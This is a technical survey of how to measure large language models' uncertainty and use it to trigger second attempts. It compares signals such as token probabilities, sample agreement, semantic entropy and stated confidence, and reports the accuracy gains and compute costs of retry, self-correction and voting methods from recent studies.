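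A confidence score used to trigger retries mainly needs discrimination, meaning that it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and its confidence is 80% on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help choose which questions to retry. A badly calibrated score can still work well. For example, a model that is often wrong might have 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, in which case a cut-off at 98.5% finds every error.

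An uncertainty score still needs a cut-off, and cut-offs transfer badly between models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a formula combining six uncertainty signals on one family of models and applied it to others. In five of six transfers, AUROC stayed between 0.806 and 0.864. But a formula fitted on Google's Gemma-3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3.

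Guessing also limits how well any signal can do on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model has accuracy a, a random guess is right with probability c, and the model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest. Then K = (a − c)/(1 − c). At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but lucky guesses look exactly like unlucky ones, so its highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a.

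Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, where a random guess is right 25% of the time (c = 0.25). By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no uncertainty signal could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.605 for agreement among samples, which is less poor when compared with that limit instead of 1. The limit is 0.99 for a model that scores 85% on a ten-option test.

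### The answer letter, before and after reasoning

For the kinetic energy question, a tester can write "The answer is (" straight after the question and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. This takes one short call and access to token probabilities. However, it measures the model's first guess, which may differ from the answer it writes after working through the problem. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared the most probable letter with the answer that models wrote out freely on MMLU. The two matched 84.5% of the time for LLaMA-2-70B-chat but only 25.2% for LLaMA-1-7B. These models are old, but any model can show the same mismatch on a question that needs calculation.

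Reading the letter's probability after the reasoning creates the opposite problem, because the probability then mostly measures how well the letter fits the preceding text. Once the text contains "which is 9 J", C follows almost automatically. If the model had forgotten to halve the result, the text would contain "18 J" and D would look just as certain.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured this on MMLU with seven models. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen letter, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. The calibration errors for four of the models were:

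| Model | All questions, direct answer | All questions, after reasoning | Same letter both times, direct | Same letter both times, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Calibration seems to improve for the two OpenAI models, but reasoning also made them more accurate, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, calibration got worse for all seven models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) ran a more extreme test on models that read images, keeping each answer in the conversation and asking the model to reason and answer again. After one round, the answer's probability was already close to 1.

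The probability of the model's answer still carries some information about whether it is correct, but it is unreliable. In one example from Fu and colleagues, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, whereas correct reasoning usually gave over 99%. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. In the six-signal formula for the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. This shows only what the probability adds once the other five signals are known, so on its own a higher probability might still indicate a correct answer in both modes. The entropy of the answer tokens was also inconsistent, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for a single model.

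The prompt affects a model's measured confidence even when the model answers directly. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of short questions. After the bare question, the answers had an average token probability of 0.149 and an AUROC of 0.568. After the prompt that had produced them, these rose to 0.732 and 0.757. When the answers were multiple-choice letters, the AUROC changed much less, by 0.043 on average. It is safest to measure the probability under the prompt that produced the answer, and to set any cut-off under that prompt too.

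### Tokens along the way

The reasoning itself contains thousands of token probabilities. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, compute three quantities from them: the highest entropy at any one token, the number of tokens with a probability below 0.5, and perplexity, which for n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ ln p(tokenⱼ)).

If every token had a probability of 0.7, the perplexity would be 1/0.7, or 1.43.

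An API usually returns only the few most probable alternatives, so Correa and de Matos rescale their probabilities to add up to one before computing entropy. In their example, five possible words with probabilities of 28%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 12% give an entropy of 1.56 nats. The maximum possible entropy is 1.61 nats for five alternatives and 3.00 for twenty, so a cut-off in nats means little unless the tester also reports how many alternatives were used.

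Much of the uncertainty in a response is about wording. A model may split its probability between "So" and "Therefore" without being uncertain about the physics of a problem. Kim and No found that even a very improbable opening can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Answer length is a more serious problem. If each token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding some entropy limit, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 5,000-token answer has a 99% chance. Hard questions tend to produce long answers, so checking for high-entropy tokens can appear to measure doubt when it is measuring length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent success of filtering by token confidence to this effect.

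Althoubi's results also support this. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807, but correcting for length lowered it to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Any token-based signal should therefore have to outperform a simple token count.

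Averaging uncertainty over the whole text can also hide the few places where the model could have chosen differently, because the average may include many tokens that only restate a settled result. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after they first reached their final answer.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Measuring how well a model's answers agree doesn't require access to its probabilities. The tester runs the same prompt several times and measures how much the final answers differ. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026, from the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, ACL) calls this "answer instability" and defines it as the entropy of the sampled answers. With five samples, it can take only a few values: 0 if all agree, 0.50 nats for a 4–1 split, 0.67 for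 3–2, and up to 1.61 if all five differ.

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts each at temperature 0.7, taking the majority answer as final:

| Five samples | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

These counts give a rough AUROC. Of the 419 right answers, 381 were unanimous, and of the 101 wrong answers, 61 were split. If the signal only distinguishes unanimous from split answers, it ranks a random right–wrong pair correctly 55% of the time, ties 41% of the time and ranks the pair backwards 4% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.76. Arana and colleagues report AUROCs for individual models ranging from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet.

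The accuracy figures at different cut-offs imply that even when exactly four of the five samples agreed, the majority answer was right slightly less than half the time.

Thirty of the 130 prompts inflate the overall result. They set a formal constraint, such as listing three colours as a JSON array, and the program recorded only whether each response obeyed it. Anyone who can check that already knows whether the response is right and doesn't need an uncertainty signal. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, compared with 0.680 on GSM8K and 0.656 on MMLU. The GSM8K and MMLU figures are better guides to how the method would do on an ordinary test.

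Althoubi found higher values with eight samples per question. Entropy over the sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879 across eight models, some trained to reason and some not. Part of the difference is probably because three of the five benchmarks were open-ended mathematics, where two independent mistakes are less likely to coincide than on a test with four options.

### Grouping answers by meaning

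Free-text answers need an extra step. Suppose five samples answer the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "I think Sydney". As strings they are all different, so their entropy is at its maximum of 1.61 nats. Grouped by meaning they split 3–2, and the entropy falls to 0.67. Semantic entropy is the entropy over such groups:

H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c),

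where p(c) is the share of samples in group c, or their share of the probability if the tester can read it.

Testers commonly form the groups with a second, smaller model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other. A grouping mistake changes the entropy even though the answers stay the same. Small samples also miss rare meanings, so *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares estimates from 10 samples with a reference value from 100.

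When answers are letters or numbers, grouping them by meaning adds almost nothing, and Arana and colleagues found no measurable advantage over plain answer instability. On free-text questions, the results depend heavily on the subject. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tests the standard method on Falcon-7B, an old model, and reports AUROCs from 0.665 on questions taken from Wikipedia passages to 0.831 on biomedical questions.

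### Confidence stated in words

The cheapest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This needs one run and no special access. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared it with agreement for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 sets of questions. They also averaged the two signals with equal weight. If two samples both answer C, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, agreement is 1, mean confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. The AUROCs were:

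| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal did alone with eight. This is the most useful result here for reasoning models whose runs are long and expensive. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so stated confidence adds finer distinctions, and Del and colleagues found that the two signals differed most when there were few samples. Performance depends on the subject, though. Stated confidence from a single sample had an AUROC of 0.792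 on engineering questions but only 0.574 on law.

Stated confidence did less well in other tests. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images and found that stated confidence performed close to chance, while semantic methods based on sampling did clearly better. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate and found that a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a plausible wrong one. The two received the same confidence in 46% of pairs. These models were small and did not reason first, so part of what Del and colleagues measured may come from the reasoning a model does before it states its confidence.

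Even when a model's confidence scores rank its answers well, they can be far from its actual accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged stated confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. The calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Further training reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2, but it changed the model's weights.

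### Confident errors

All these signals assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 will answer "Sydney" five times out of five in 90% of tests, and will look as certain as it does about Paris. Forty of the 101 errors that Arana and colleagues recorded were unanimous, so a trigger based on disagreement would have missed them.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors separately. They took wrong greedy answers and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, they called the error self-consistent. They then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers, using four models and two sets of factual questions:

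| Signal | AUROC, samples differ | AUROC, all samples repeat the error |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on self-consistent errors. By definition, the model's sampled answers don't disagree on these errors, but they do disagree on some questions it gets right, so its right answers can look more uncertain. Token probability had a better chance of detecting these errors, but it also lost most of its value. Asking the model whether its answer was right lost the least, keeping a little over half of its average margin above chance. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

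Very high probabilities may still contain a little information about whether an answer is correct. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Agreement was close to useless for these answers, with AUROCs of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the model's output did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but was still too weak to catch most confident errors.

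Models make fewer mistakes with reasoning turned on, but they are more likely to repeat the ones they make. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Turning reasoning on raised that chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

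A different model can help when the original makes self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But any gain from using a second model doesn't come from the first model's weights alone.

### Questions with more than one reading

A model asked for the capital of Georgia may answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half. The entropy of its answers is 0.69 nats, the same as for a model that splits evenly between "Sydney" and "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. But the first model may reliably give the right capital when the question specifies the country or the US state, and a second attempt at the original question would not reveal which Georgia the user meant.

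Uncertainty about an answer can come from the question, which researchers call aleatoric, or from gaps in what the model has learned, which they call epistemic. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the usual measures do not distinguish the two, even when combined, and grouping answers by meaning works less well when several answers are valid. The paper proposes a separate classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous.

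*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical questions, describes another approach: generating several clarified versions of the question and measuring how much the answers vary between them. If the model always answers "Tbilisi" for the country and "Atlanta" for the US state, the entropy within each version is 0 and all 0.69 nats come from the wording. For Australia, the model would still give the same mixture of Sydney and Canberra for each clarified version, so the uncertainty comes from the model. The method needs many extra calls, and someone has to think of the right clarifications or trust a model to do so.

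A benchmark's answer key usually accepts only one reading of an ambiguous question, so a retry may gain or lose a point depending on which reading the model happens to answer.

### Which models still expose token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model from public weights can read all its token probabilities. Access to closed models' token probabilities has become more restricted. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log probabilities and does not let users set the temperature or top-p. It also has no setting that turns reasoning off, so a tester cannot get the model's answer letter before it reasons.

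Some older OpenAI models give partial access to log probabilities. Developers on the company's forum reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities with reasoning effort set to "none", but not when they also required a fixed output format. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* shows that the API rejected requests for log probabilities from other GPT-5 models, with a message that reasoning models do not support them.

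Google has also restricted access to log probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. A developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, later asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. According to the reply on Google's forum, this is intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities, but these don't show how certain a newer model is.

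That leaves evaluators of closed models with agreement among samples, which Arana and colleagues used, and stated confidence. Del and colleagues tested both on open models, but neither requires access to probabilities. Both still work when the provider fixes the temperature, as long as the provider samples at all. But a tester who cannot raise the temperature cannot increase disagreement among the samples, and a model run at a low temperature will look more certain of its answers than the same weights would at a higher one.

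## Using uncertainty to trigger a second attempt, and what it costs

Methods that give a second attempt only to questions the model seems unsure about share an outline:

1. The model answers the question once.
2. A program computes an uncertainty signal from that attempt, such as the entropy over the answer letters.
3. The program compares the signal with a threshold.
4. If the signal is on the uncertain side, the model tries again. The new prompt may contain only the question, or it may add something, such as the first answer.
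5. A rule decides which answer stands. The simplest rule always takes the second one.

The trigger can use only information available before the second attempt. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes it from a rule that generates two answers to every question and then picks one. Such a rule may be accurate, but it can't save computation because the model has already generated both answers.

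Some uncertainty signals take more compute than the retry they trigger. Measuring agreement among five samples takes five calls, and the tester can then take a majority vote over those samples without further calls. To be worthwhile, the retry has to be more accurate than that vote as well as the first answer.

### What a retry adds to accuracy

If r is the share of questions that get a second attempt, g the share of those on which the retry turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the share on which it does the opposite, then

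final accuracy = first accuracy + r(g − h).

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the trigger sends 400 of the 1,000 to a second attempt. The second attempt repairs 60 answers and breaks 20. Then r = 400/1,000 = 0.40, g = 60/400 = 0.15 and h = 20/400 = 0.05. The gain is 0.40 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.04, or four percentage points, whereas counting only the repairs would give six. Accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, with 40% more calls.

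Both g and h depend on how many of the retried answers were wrong to begin with. If a is the first accuracy on the retried questions, R the share of wrong answers the retry repairs and H the share of right answers it breaks, then g = (1 − a)R and h = aH. A retry therefore helps only where

a < R / (R + H).

If 200 of the 400 retried answers were right at first, then R is 30%, H is 10%, and the break-even point is 75%. The model was right on 500 of the other 600 questions, or 83%. If the tester retried those too and the rates stayed the same, the second attempt would repair 30 answers and break 50, and overall accuracy would fall to 72%.

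Retrying every question is risky for strong models. A model that is right 95% of the time and corrects 30% of its errors when it retries will lose accuracy overall if it also changes more than about 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

### Trying again with nothing new

The simplest second attempt is to replace the first answer with a new sample from the same prompt. On average, this doesn't improve accuracy. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of the reverse, so gains and losses cancel out. Replacing the answer helps only if the uncertainty signal distinguishes an attempt that went badly from a question that is hard. Otherwise the tester needs to take a vote over several new samples or use a different prompt.

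Google used a method of this kind, which it called "uncertainty-routed" chain of thought, for a well-known MMLU result in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models. The model wrote 8 or 32 chains of thought for each question. If agreement among them passed a threshold, the program used the most frequent answer. Otherwise, it used the model's greedy answer without a chain of thought. This reverses the usual order, because the step that takes the most compute comes first and the uncertain questions get the greedy answer.

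Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy decoding, 85.0% with 32 chains alone and 90.0% with routing. GPT-4 scored 84.2% with greedy decoding and 87.3% with routing. So GPT-4 was 0.2 points ahead with greedy decoding but 2.7 points behind with routing. Gemini Ultra passed 89.8%, the benchmark's estimate for human experts, only with routing.

The five-point gap between the chains alone and the routed version is surprisingly large. For example, if a fifth of the questions lacked a consensus, greedy answers to those questions would have to be 25 points more accurate than the vote. Routing also saved no computation, since every question got all 32 chains.

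Adaptive voting saves computation by stopping once the result is clear. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine it with a filter in a method they call DeepConf. For each question, the model first writes 16 complete chains. The program measures confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the chains' lowest values to set a cut-off. The model then writes further chains, and the program abandons any whose confidence drops below the cut-off. Confident chains count for more in the vote. Sampling stops when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 chains.

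The stricter version sets the cut-off so that only the most confident tenth of the first 16 chains would pass. Its results on competition mathematics include:

| Model and test | One attempt | Vote over 512 | DeepConf | Tokens saved against 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |
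| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |

The token savings look large because the baseline uses so many tokens. In the second row, DeepConf still used as many tokens as about 78 full chains, and it scored six points higher than a single attempt.

A milder version that drops only the least confident tenth of chains used 19–59% fewer tokens than the full vote, with accuracy between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from stopping early. Strict filtering can lower accuracy when a model is confident and wrong. When the program had all 512 chains from GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT and kept only the tenth with the most confident endings, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

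### Showing the model its earlier answer

In the most studied design, the model sees its first answer and an instruction to reconsider it. Work from 2023 had already found that models often made their reasoning worse this way when they got no outside feedback. Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to calculate repair and breakage rates. Zhang tested 29 open models on GSM8K, on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and on Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that include logic puzzles, the reasoning benchmark BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. In every row below, the model revised all its answers, with no trigger:

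| Study, model and test | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| Zhang, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48% | 4% | +6.5 |
| Zhang, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64% | 26% | 3% | +7.3 |
| Zhang, Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |
| Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 76% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
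| Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
| Stav and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |

The two Llama rows show the effect of accuracy on the first attempt. Both models corrected 35% of their errors. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose.

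That gain is weak evidence for the value of reconsidering, though, because the second attempt mostly made up for a bad first protocol. Pushkin and colleagues prompted the same Llama model with the question alone and got 67.3% on GSM8K in one attempt, far more than the 43.0% it reached here after revision.

The logic puzzles ask for true and false values that satisfy a formula. They are hard to solve but easy to check, since the model only has to put the values into the formula, and none of the five models changed more than 2.1 correct answers per hundred questions to wrong ones. Checking an answer to an expert-level HLE question takes nearly the same knowledge as answering it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right both times on only 2.5% of those questions, close to the 1.5% or so expected if its second answers were independent of its first.

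*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, reports a net loss. Five models with no extended reasoning corrected 233 wrong answers but changed 342 correct answers to wrong ones. In about 70% of those 342 cases, the model had identified a fault that did not exist. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as the break-even formula would predict.

The wording of the request to reconsider also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different instructions to reconsider, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least. Compared with that one, pushier instructions made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 20% of its correct answers, though that is only four out of 20.

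Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. A strong model's few errors are likely to be on the questions it finds hardest.

Zhang also trained classifiers to act as the trigger, using information from the first attempt such as its confidence. The results vary a lot:

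| Model and test | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Revise when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, nearly all the gain comes from revising, and the trigger adds 0.6 points. Comparing only with the first answers would have attributed 26 points to the trigger. The second row is the best case for a trigger, because revising everything hurts and revising selectively helps. In the third row, using the trigger eliminated a gain of 27.6 points. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every threshold came from separate data.

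Another way to limit breakages is to revise several answers and then vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) has a model write eight solutions and put each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction. Individual corrections sometimes fixed an answer and sometimes broke one, but voting over the eight results suppressed isolated breakages. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.0% with greedy decoding, 79.0% with an ordinary vote over eight solutions and 81.6% with revision. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% with the ordinary vote to 58.0% with revision. It still reached 55.6% without the criticism step, so most of the gain came from rewriting. Both methods vote over eight solutions, but revision takes 104 model calls per question, compared with eight for the ordinary vote.

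### Reasoning models that have already checked

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then goes on checking it before it replies. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and had another model mark every place where a response stated a possible final answer. People who reviewed a sample judged 94% of the marks correct. The averages for four of the models were:

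| Model | Accuracy of first stated answer | Final accuracy | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Similarly, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85–95% of checks of intermediate steps only confirmed the earlier work. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Magistral-Small wrote nearly 6,000 tokens after its first answer on MATH-500, where that answer was already right 94% of the time.

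The checking adds 1.5 to 3.5 points for these four models, but a second attempt with the instruction "check your answer" repeats what a reasoning model has usually just done.

Forcing a model to continue even longer may do harm. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to finish. On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper also reports that, from about 7,000 tokens onwards, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. That would make accuracy fall from that point, but it rose by two points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. The accuracy figures support a plateau, and the decline after it is too small to mean much on 60 problems.

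None of these studies includes the flagship models of late 2026, whose repair and breakage rates may be different.

### A report of uncertain tokens

Correa and de Matos's Entropy-Guided Loop gives the model more information for its second attempt. The first attempt is an ordinary response from GPT-4.1 mini. The program retries if perplexity exceeds 1.4, if any token's entropy exceeds 1.5 nats, or if at least three tokens have a probability below 0.5. The model then gets its first response back with a list of the uncertain tokens, the words around each one, and the alternatives with their probabilities. In the published example, the list shows that the model came close to writing "unlikely" instead of "likely" in an answer about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2030.

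Correa and de Matos report that the loop retried 31.2% of responses and raised output from 78.3% to 94.7% of a reasoning model's quality. Quality fell by 4.9 points when they left the alternatives out of the report and by 2.3 points when they left out the surrounding words, which suggests that the gain comes partly from the report's content and not only from the extra attempt.

The evidence is thin, however. Human raters scored quality relative to the reasoning model, and the researchers, who work for the company behind the method, chose most of the questions themselves. The 31% trigger rate is also puzzling. In their sample of 50,000 tokens, 10% had a probability below 0.4. A 100-token response would then contain about ten such tokens, so a rule that fires at three should fire on nearly every response of that length.

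### Branching at uncertain steps

A second attempt doesn't have to start from the beginning. In Entropy-Gated Branching, the program watches the model's entropy as it reasons and explores alternatives only where the entropy is high. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, start from beam search over reasoning steps, which keeps K partial solutions and writes W continuations of each at every step. A reward model scores all K × W candidates, and the best K survive. In the gated version, a partial solution gets W continuations only if its entropy exceeds a threshold, and otherwise gets one. With U uncertain partial solutions, the number of candidates is

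K + (W − 1)U.

Li and colleagues use K = 3 and W = 5, so when only one of the three partial solutions is uncertain, the step needs 7 candidates instead of 15. Their thresholds are 1.5 and 2 bits (1.04 and 1.39 nats). To justify the signal, they examined 50 entropy spikes and found a flawed reasoning step at 39 of them.

On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.8% with one ordinary attempt, 47.6% with beam search and 52.4% with gated branching. Qwen3-8B scored 82.4%, 84.6% and 82.2% with the same three methods, so it gained nothing from gated branching. Gated branching was 31–75% faster than beam search, which is much slower than a single attempt.

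The 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained specifically to evaluate mathematics, selects every branch that survives, so the gains don't come from the tested model's weights alone. When the tested model is Llama-3.2-1B, the reward model is about seven times its size.

### A rewritten conversation

Models do worse when a user gives them a task piece by piece over several messages. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) treats a sudden rise in uncertainty as a sign that the model has lost track of the task. After each turn, it compares the response's average token entropy with that of the previous turn. If the rise exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt. The model then answers that prompt in a new chat, without access to the old one, and the conversation continues from there.

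GPT-4o-mini averaged 73.8 out of 100 across five kinds of task when it got the whole task at once, and 44.3 when it got the task in pieces. Repeating all earlier messages at every turn raised the lower score to 54.0, and ERGO raised it to 71.8. ERGO raised GPT-4o's score from 51.4 to 75.6. Khalid and colleagues also checked whether the trigger was just detecting longer responses, as some token-based signals do. They found almost no correlation between changes in entropy and changes in length for Phi-4.

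But the resets can't easily account for gains of this size. GPT-4o had one reset per 51 turns, and a task took about six turns, so at most about 12% of tasks had a reset. The gain from resets is r(g − h), which can't be larger than r, the share of tasks reset. Yet GPT-4o gained 24 points, and GPT-4o-mini gained 27.5 points with at most about 21% of its tasks reset. Unless the published averages hide tasks with many more resets, at least part of the difference has another source. One possible source is the baseline, which Khalid and colleagues took from an earlier paper and did not rerun.

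Their test of reset timing is more convincing. They reset Llama-3.1-8B at random, every five turns, or when entropy rose, with 50 questions per task. On a task about calling software functions, entropy-based resets improved the score by 12.5 points, compared with 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for fixed ones. They also used the fewest resets, at 41. On database queries, entropy-based resets gained 40.0 points against 26.1 for fixed resets, but the model was reset 96 times rather than 44, so the extra resets may explain the difference.

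### Calls, tokens and delay

The designs differ greatly in cost, and each looks cheap on some measure:

| Design | Calls per question | Tokens or price | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise with the first answer in view (Zhang; Stav and colleagues) | 2, or 3 with a separate critique; fewer on average with a trigger | The new prompt includes the first answer | One or two more calls in a row |
| Report of uncertain tokens (Correa and de Matos) | 1.31 on average | 72% more than one attempt | 40% more on retried questions, 12% on average |
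| Gated branching (Li and colleagues) | Varies with entropy | 3 to 15 candidates per step, plus the reward model | 31–75% faster than beam search |
| Rewritten conversation (Khalid and colleagues) | 2 extra per reset | One reset per 5 to 51 turns, depending on the model | Two more calls in a row at each reset |
| Routed chain of thought (*Gemini*) | 32, or 33 without a consensus | 32 chains on every question | About one long chain if all run at once |
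| DeepConf, strict version | 16 to 512 | 44–85% less than 512 full chains | At least one full chain before the cut-off exists |
| Revise eight solutions and vote (Bilal and colleagues) | 104 | Every call after the first re-reads earlier text | 13 calls in a row |

Running extra calls in parallel raises the cost but adds little latency. A triggered retry adds to both, because it can't start until the first attempt finishes.

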